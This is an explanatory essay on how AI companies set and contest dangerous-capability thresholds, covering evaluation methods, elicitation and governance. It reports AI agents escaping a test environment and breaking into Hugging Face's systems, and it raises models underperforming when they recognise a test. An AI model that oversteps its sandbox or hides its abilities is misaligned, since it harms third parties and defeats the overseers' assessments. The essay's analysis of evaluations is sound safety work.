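# Why judgments that an AI system has reached a dangerous capability are contestable

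## How an AI model comes to be judged dangerously capable

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for a few abilities that could help someone do harm on a very large scale. They write down in advance what level of each ability would call for stronger protections, and this level is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology, for instance, is reached when a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A capability trigger is a rule requiring safeguards once a model crosses the threshold, whether or not the model has misbehaved. The formal decision about whether a model has crossed the threshold is called a determination.

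According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview from the evaluation group METR, the first company piloted a frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of these policies included capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that build on these company policies.

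### Why act on ability

Waiting for a model to misbehave would miss much of the danger, because a model may behave normally while someone misuses it. It answers a would-be poisoner's laboratory questions exactly as it answers a virologist's. Developers also have little chance to learn from experience with the kinds of harm at issue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits its closest tracking to abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. If those conditions hold, the first clear evidence from real-world use is the disaster itself.

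A drawback of this approach is that a company restricts a model that has hurt nobody, based on a prediction. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to harden its infrastructure after some of its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause was a response to the agents' conduct, but in August OpenAI also applied a capability trigger when it restricted Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in, because of how well Astra did on tests.

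### The usual domains

Three domains recur across the company policies. The oldest concern is chemical and biological weapons, where the thresholds usually separate known weapons from new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. It has another for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new one.

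The second domain is hacking. OpenAI has two levels for it, High and Critical, while Anthropic's current table of thresholds does not include it.

The third, automated AI research, is less directly dangerous. A model that speeds up AI development could lead to every other dangerous ability before anyone can prepare for it. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Companies have reworded these thresholds several times. Google DeepMind's list also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

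### One determination from start to finish

Astra's hacking ability is a good example because OpenAI published most of the steps it took to assess it. The assessment starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and what obstacles they currently face. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in to international finance with losses in the billions.

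The threshold turns the threat model into a description of ability. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened (roughly, well-defended) real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits") without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

The next step is to test the model. Nobody can safely let it attack a real power grid, so most tests are proxy tests, which use measurable tasks in place of the dangerous one. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second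 set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Test results depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. For its hardest trials, OpenAI ran Astra inside a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts), with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched but could not contribute ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound, since longer runs, better prompts or further training might bring out more. A model's latent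 capability is what it could do under the best elicitation available to the people of concern, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that and a test result.

A score also needs a baseline, such as an earlier model's score. The security lab Irregular, testing for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is in tension with the browser and operating-system results.

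The other baseline is human performance. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI set the bar at 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. Astra scored 63%. But OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology questions, and when it counted every refusal or partial answer as a success, the score rose to 90%. Whether Astra passed depends on that counting rule, which is defensible if the purpose is to avoid underestimating the model.

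Under OpenAI's framework, the test results next go into an internal Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study. It does not decide on test scores alone, but also weighs how sound the tests were and any other evidence.

OpenAI reached its finding on Astra in two stages. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as *Path to Astra* (2026) reports. The system card, released with the model on September 3, rates Astra as Critical in hacking, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

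Some judgments concern a company's research as a whole. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met. The company based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the same threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

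### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. These rules may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework that contains them because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

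At Anthropic, the decision is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

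Anthropic's response when a model crosses a capability threshold has also become less automatic. According to GovAI, the company promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

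Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and defines each as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Under the February 2025 edition of the company's framework, internal councils such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response.

Outside evaluators can test, comment and sometimes publish, but they do not decide whether a model is dangerously capable. OpenAI brings them in when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and when doing so is "available and feasible". Their access can be limited. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had little time and could not complete tests of the model on long tasks using tools.

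Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and are free to publish their disagreements.

Governments mostly regulate the procedure for judging whether a model is dangerously capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces the relevant provisions of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, including how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it. The EU's code calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Under both provisions, the developer sets the thresholds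 and judges its own model against them.

### Two errors and the burden of proof

A company can wrongly conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold for a dangerous capability (a missed crossing) or that it has (a false alarm). When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it gave both errors as reasons for abandoning tests fixed in advance, which may overlook new risks or be too strict. OpenAI aims to avoid both with tests that have high recall, meaning they catch most real crossings, and high precision, meaning most of their alarms are real.

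If a company fails to recognize that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may release the model without adequate protection. A false alarm does less harm in any single case, but it is still harmful. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful may end up setting the pace. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but with the same evidence, a company can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

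When the evidence is inconclusive, the same scores can lead to opposite outcomes depending on what has to be shown. If safeguards start only after someone has shown that a model crossed the threshold, an inconclusive result adds no safeguards. Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless someone shows that the model has not crossed it.

In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and it tightened safeguards on this basis for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI announced a similar precaution on August 7. It did not yet believe that Astra was Critical, but it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. The model passed the bar on three of four tests, two of which may be close to saturation, meaning that models score too high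 for the test to tell them apart. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion.

The standard of ruling out a dangerous capability gets harder to apply as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy's public log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that less would depend on the finding. A rule-out standard amounts to permanent safeguards if no capable model can pass it, and gives much less protection than its name suggests if a company can satisfy it with a subjective judgment.

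People can dispute a determination at any of these points:

1. whether the threshold is worded so that evidence could settle it
2. whether the testers drew out what the model can do
3. whether the model held back because it recognized the test
4. whether high scores mean that a novice could really make a known biological weapon
5. how far to trust expert opinion where no adequate test exists, as with novel weapons
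6. which evaluator to believe when readings of a model's hacking ability conflict
7. whether faster AI progress comes from AI or from more staff and computing power
8. how much margin for error to leave, and who decides while the dispute is still open

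## Wording a threshold so that evidence can settle it

Many disputes about what a model can do begin with how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". To apply it, an evaluator has to know who is getting the help, what those people could do without the model, and how much help counts as significant.

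### Help for whom, compared with what, and how much

Anthropic partly specifies whom the model would have to help, giving people with undergraduate degrees in science or engineering as its example. That covers both a lone physics graduate and a group of young microbiologists, who need very different amounts of help. Anthropic does not specify what the model's help should be compared with. A model that explains a laboratory technique looks very useful compared with a textbook, less useful compared with a search engine, and barely useful compared with last year's chatbots.

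OpenAI does fix the comparison in its High threshold for biology, which measures a model's help to novices against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline stays the same, small gains from successive models add up. If evaluators compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of models could each add a little without any of them crossing the threshold. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that a model can cross the threshold while offering today's would-be attackers nothing they could not get from a freely available rival model.

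No company gives a number for how much help is too much. Anthropic writes "significantly", OpenAI "meaningful" and Google DeepMind "at severe scale". The phrase "serious potential" also requires a judgment about odds, since it could describe a weapon with a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing mass death.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic concedes that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold. The upper threshold at the time covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams build weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic accepted that "many models already" did this if the wording was taken literally. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the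 risk it had in mind. That judgment about the danger may well be right, but outsiders can check a model against a written threshold much more easily than against a company's intentions.

In May, Anthropic replaced the sentence with the current one, which describes models that can stand in for world-leading specialists. Footnotes suggest that there are hundreds of such specialists, that the team using the model would have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and that the comparison should be with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. They also lower the required level of harm, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a model meets this description, but people who disagree about it are at least more likely to interpret it the same way.

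### One model, different verdicts

The three companies' main thresholds differ in both what they measure and how precise they are. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from its September 2025 edition, as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training. Upper: substitutes for world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats, compared with 2021 tools. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle alone | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
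| Hacking | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Produces a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates |

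OpenAI's hacking thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would result. A model that can break into reasonably well-defended company networks without human help meets OpenAI's High threshold. Under Google DeepMind's wording, an evaluator must also estimate how much damage attackers would add by using the model, and could conclude that the added damage would not be severe.

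A threshold could also miss a model that adds severe harm, for example by making skilled hackers many times faster without automating a whole attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this concern about OpenAI's High threshold because the threshold "requires 'automating'". That reading is open to dispute, since OpenAI's sentence covers models that remove bottlenecks "including by automating" attacks, which could mean that automation is only one way to qualify.

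In April 2026, Anterola and colleagues judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High capability, but the model triggered nothing in Anthropic's own policy. Evaluators had given models ten attempts each to take over a simulated corporate network, a task of 32 steps. Mythos Preview succeeded six times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twice. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and released it with the corresponding safeguards. Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy had listed hacking as a possible danger whose exact threshold was "not clear at present", and Anthropic dropped the entry in February 2026 without resolving the question. Anthropic could still choose to restrict Mythos Preview, but no threshold required it to do so.

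### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

People can also agree that a threshold applies and disagree about what follows from it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, and for the first time applied its safeguards for High hacking ability. The model's system card describes this as a precaution taken without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. Chief executive Sam Altman was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

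OpenAI's framework includes safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The complaint mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model had high hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

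Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also disputed the finding on autonomy, pointing out that the model's less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts.

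OpenAI handled the two halves of its rule differently. It applied safeguards without proof of High hacking ability, but left out other safeguards because autonomy had not been demonstrated. Even if OpenAI interpreted "in conjunction with" correctly, its framework would still need to state who bears the burden of proof on autonomy. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

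The argument resumed in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, interviewed experts who thought the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the threshold, but saw room for dispute because it requires exploits "of all severity levels". The break-in may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Johnston added that models able to work for days by themselves clearly had the autonomy that OpenAI had found lacking in February.

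OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models were Critical. In September, it announced that Astra had reached that level and called it the first model to receive the designation, which implies that the models behind the break-in never did. The announcement paraphrased the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" and did not mention severity levels, so Astra's designation did little to settle what that phrase requires.

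### What it means to double progress

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research twice in 2026, each time because the existing wording could cover something the company did not mean. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from April, specified that it meant the rate of improvement.

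These are different quantities because researchers are only one input to progress. In Anthropic's example, developers use 3 times as much computing power in a year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which gives a 9-fold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply from year to year, so two such years give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress therefore means achieving an 81-fold scaleup in one year.

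Suppose AI makes researchers so productive that algorithms advance at twice the usual rate, becoming 9 times as efficient in a year instead of 3. If computing power still only triples, the total gain is 27-fold, which equals one and a half years of ordinary progress. To reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three times the usual rate. Even 27-fold may be too high, because researchers who produce ideas twice as fast may have to wait for computers to test them. Measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers, such as METR's, therefore cannot by themselves show whether a model has crossed this threshold.

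Another problem with version 3.1 was that its threshold could apply even if progress was no faster than before, because it compared the actual rate of progress with the rate expected if AI had made no significant contribution to the research. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, perhaps because computing power became scarce, and that AI tools brought it back to 9-fold. The threshold would then apply because AI had doubled the rate, since progress at 3-fold a year takes two years to reach 9-fold.

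In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic decided that this should not count. Progress must now also be at least twice the fastest pace that developers sustained over three or more generations of models before AI contributed much. In the example, that means 81-fold progress. The company reasoned that if AI merely offsets a slowdown, the trend may well continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. The April version also required only that continuing the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely".

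Both changes fit the stated purpose, and both make the threshold harder to cross. They would suit someone worried about runaway acceleration better than someone worried that AI systems will take over research that humans can no longer check, which could happen at any speed. Applying the threshold still requires judgment, including about how fast progress would have been without AI. The test also covers a doubling that Anthropic observes "or expect[s]", which helps explain how the company could declare the threshold met in November, one day after finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. In the changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

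### Fixed tests and open descriptions

One way to avoid arguments about wording is to name the deciding tests in advance. Anthropic did this in its 2023 policy but switched to affirmative cases in October 2024. It cited the risk that tests named in advance would miss threshold crossings or raise false alarms, and said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

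Anthropic ran into problems in its first year under the policy. It replaced its placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with ones it considered better, although on one reading the policy required it to amend the text first. The policy also automatically required stronger safeguards if a model reached a set level of ability to survive and spread independently. Anthropic later concluded that this level did not justify them, so it revised the policy to make the level a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. In the same revision, it dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer.

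Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, from their proposal because models already scored about 93%, and they rejected a set of written questions about biological threats for the same reason. A numerical limit can also be more precise than the evidence used to check it. In Anthropic's trials of help with laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 4.5 improved people's scores by a factor of 1.97, just under the limit of 2 set beforehand. The trials were small and came without error ranges, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

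Critics argue that open descriptions let a company decide what counts as evidence after it has seen the results. Anterola and colleagues object that Anthropic now settles in each system card what it could have established in its policy. They also fear a race to the bottom, because a company with weak or uncheckable criteria can claim to be as safe as its competitors, which then face pressure to relax their own criteria. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging in its policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would like third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

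Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines the two approaches. The company sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert assessments, below each critical capability level. A model that reaches one must undergo a closer assessment of whether it is near the critical level. A stale or overly strict test can therefore cause extra work, but it cannot settle whether the model is near that level. If the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. It accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". This combination seems better than either approach alone, provided that the company publishes its alert thresholds and explains any change to them. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether it moved a threshold because the test was flawed or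 because the result was inconvenient.

### Attempts at a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for every company and a shared way of measuring them. For AI research, they look for a minimum that all three companies have already accepted. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which the researchers take to mean three. Three months at that rate bring fifteen months' worth of progress, twelve more than usual. A year at Anthropic's doubled rate also brings twelve extra months' worth. The researchers treat the two thresholds as equivalent in this sense and adopt OpenAI's, which is harder to trigger, as the common minimum.

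They then applied it to Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 when it appeared 134 days later, a gain of about 44 points a year. The baseline, measured between two earlier Claude models, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well short of five times.

The result also shows that the equivalence has limits. If Anthropic kept up a rate of 2.7 for a year, and automation plausibly explained it, the company's own doubling rule could apply while the common minimum never would. The measure also doesn't distinguish between causes of faster progress, so a large purchase of computing power could trigger it. The researchers reply that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its source. They published on July 20 using Anthropic's April wording,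 which the company had replaced twelve days earlier.

For hacking and biology, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They compare the totals with and without AI, then adjust the difference for how widely the developer releases the model. They estimate that public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from hacking. To bring this below $1 billion, a figure taken from SB 53, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

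The inputs are much weaker than these figures suggest. The estimate scales with worldwide cybercrime losses, which it takes to be $500 billion a year, though the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose their own illustrative values for success rates and access restrictions. They also count no benefit from defenders using AI. If such use canceled all the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain. SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident, not to a year's total. The researchers make a firm claim only about public access, where the estimate exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime losses.

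The paper concludes that nobody can yet set a defensible minimum for biology. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If only one group in a thousand could produce and spread an agent, perfect help with planning would still leave the overall chance at no more than one in a thousand. Researchers can check estimates for hacking against breach reports and simulated attacks, but they have almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks. The paper therefore says that a future threshold should measure how much an AI system increases success at the hardest physical and practical stages, and it identifies the expert estimates still missing.

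A model would reach the lowest proposed threshold for hacking by completing the 32-step network takeover at least some of the time, which no model before 2026 had done. This threshold also does not depend on the dollar estimates. To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, the researchers require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the precaution has no effect. Failures are not conclusive either, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time.

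The rule also lets a model process at most 100 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) in each attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, with no sign of leveling off, so a model judged safe under the rule might complete the attack if someone paid for a longer run.

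## Drawing out what the model can do

Testers choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power for a test. Attackers choose these for themselves, and they need only one combination that works.

Testers have time to try only a few of the methods that attackers could use, so a test score is a lower bound on a model's latent capability, with two exceptions. The testers may use a method that no attacker has, or the success may not be genuine, as when OpenAI's Astra passed a hacking task by recalling a different published flaw.

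### What "can" means for a model

Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, including things it has never done. Philosophers have long argued about what "can" means when applied to people, and Harding and Sharadin (2024) extend that literature to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". These conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings for generating text.

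They illustrate this with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin keeps this ability when the lights are dim or he is distracted, so mistakes under those conditions do not prove that he lacks it. Someone without the ability could also get the right answers, by memorizing the labels of those particular vases or by sorting them by wear, if wear happens to match authenticity. Similarly, a model that has memorized a test's answers may pass without having the ability being tested.

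A model can "try" to do a task without having a mind. To test for this, Harding and Sharadin suggest checking whether the model's answer changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. A model told to answer every question with 57 will get 23 + 34 right, but it will give the same answer to 24 + 34, so the correct answer isn't evidence that it can add. Evaluators should discard such outputs before judging the ability. They should discard refusals for the same reason, since refusing every question about pathogens doesn't show whether the model could answer them.

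Under this definition, reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish that the model has the ability, but failure shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions tested.

It also leaves room for argument about what counts as the same model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. On their view, a new prompt only changes the model's conditions, but fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular purpose, produces a different model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar line between "latent" abilities, which prompting or adjusting a model's internal activity can bring out, and "absent" ones, which need explicit training. This distinction matters to people studying how models learn, but it matters much less for a safety threshold, because an attacker who can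 afford the training gets the ability whether the training revealed it or created it. The latent capability that concerns regulators and developers therefore includes both kinds.

People can also disagree about how reliably a model must succeed to count as having a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a probability of success and sets a minimum that separates stable ability from lucky guesses. This suits a product that has to work most of the time, but an attacker who can keep retrying may need only an occasional success. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability depends on the ability, and that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

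### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to have a disruptive effect on computer attack or defense. That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran some of the tests with a scaffold named Project Naptime.

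Meta's version gave the model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would break the program. The model could not write out its reasoning or run the program. Naptime gave the model up to 16 steps in which it could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime also checked automatically whether an answer worked. The table gives average scores on the buffer-overflow tests, in which the model has to exploit a common type of memory error. A score of 1.00 means the model passed every test.

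| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the scaffold raised scores far more than retries did. Twenty attempts with the original prompt produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 with more attempts. One attempt with the Naptime scaffold scored 0.71. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same scaffold. Smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls without a mistake, so a scaffold that reveals a large elicitation gap in one model may reveal none in a weaker one.

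The wording of the prompt also affected scores. The original instructions left out that the model had to exploit a flaw. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Some of the gains elsewhere came from fixing the test. On a harder set of memory-corruption problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. The researchers then noticed that some problems had an easy, unintended solution, and when they removed it, the score with Naptime fell to 0.55. On the corrected problems, a more consistent crash detector raised the original prompt's single-attempt score from 0.12 to 0.26 without Naptime.

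Glazunov and Brand still thought that such systems needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Naptime then became Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind. Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it the same day they learned of it, in early October (Google Project Zero, 2024). The system was built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Willison (2024). That model had scored 0.02 on the buffer-overflow tests after 20 attempts with the original prompt. One discovery by a specialist team does not establish a general ability to hack, but it is hard to reconcile with a score so close to zero.

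Scaffolds can also lower scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One scaffold split each question among several copies of the model and lost most of the multiple-choice options. Average safety scores fell by 7.3 percentage points. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras did not test dangerous abilities, but a scaffold that garbles the question could presumably hide those too. An evaluator who sees no improvement with one scaffold has learned little about how the model would perform with others.

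### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A success rate low enough to look like failure could therefore be sufficient for an attacker willing to try many times.

Testers need many attempts to rule out a low success rate. Suppose a model fails 30 times in a row. If its true success rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), which is just unlikely enough for testers to reject that rate by the usual 5% standard. They couldn't rule out rates below about 9.5%. At a true rate of 2%, for example, 30 straight failures are more likely than not. To rule out 2% by the same standard, testers would need to see about 150 straight failures.

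These calculations assume that attempts are independent. If a model lacks a necessary piece of knowledge, it will fail every time. A 2% average over 100 tasks could mean that the model always solves two of them and never solves the rest, in which case retries add nothing. An average over many tasks is therefore little help in estimating how much retries would add unless evaluators also publish the success rate for each task.

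An attacker must also be able to recognize a success and keep trying after failures. Someone testing a hacking tool on a copy of the software learns within seconds whether it broke in. Someone following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks before discovering the mistake. On a live network, each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total computing budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, but by only about three points on advanced mathematics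 and on a set of real software problems. Newer models usually gained less from the split, and a few did worse, because they made better use of one long attempt.

The researchers also let models submit several answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they were not. Even the 9-point gain may overstate the models' ability, since any correct submission counted, while a user who doesn't know the answer has to pick one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most of the tests. Telling a model whether it is right is realistic when an attacker could also check the answer, for instance by running the code, but much less so for open-ended expert advice.

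### The computing budget

Models that work with tools use tokens as they read, reason and act, and most tests stop them at a fixed number. Until late 2025 this limit made little difference in hacking tests, because models got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security lab Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

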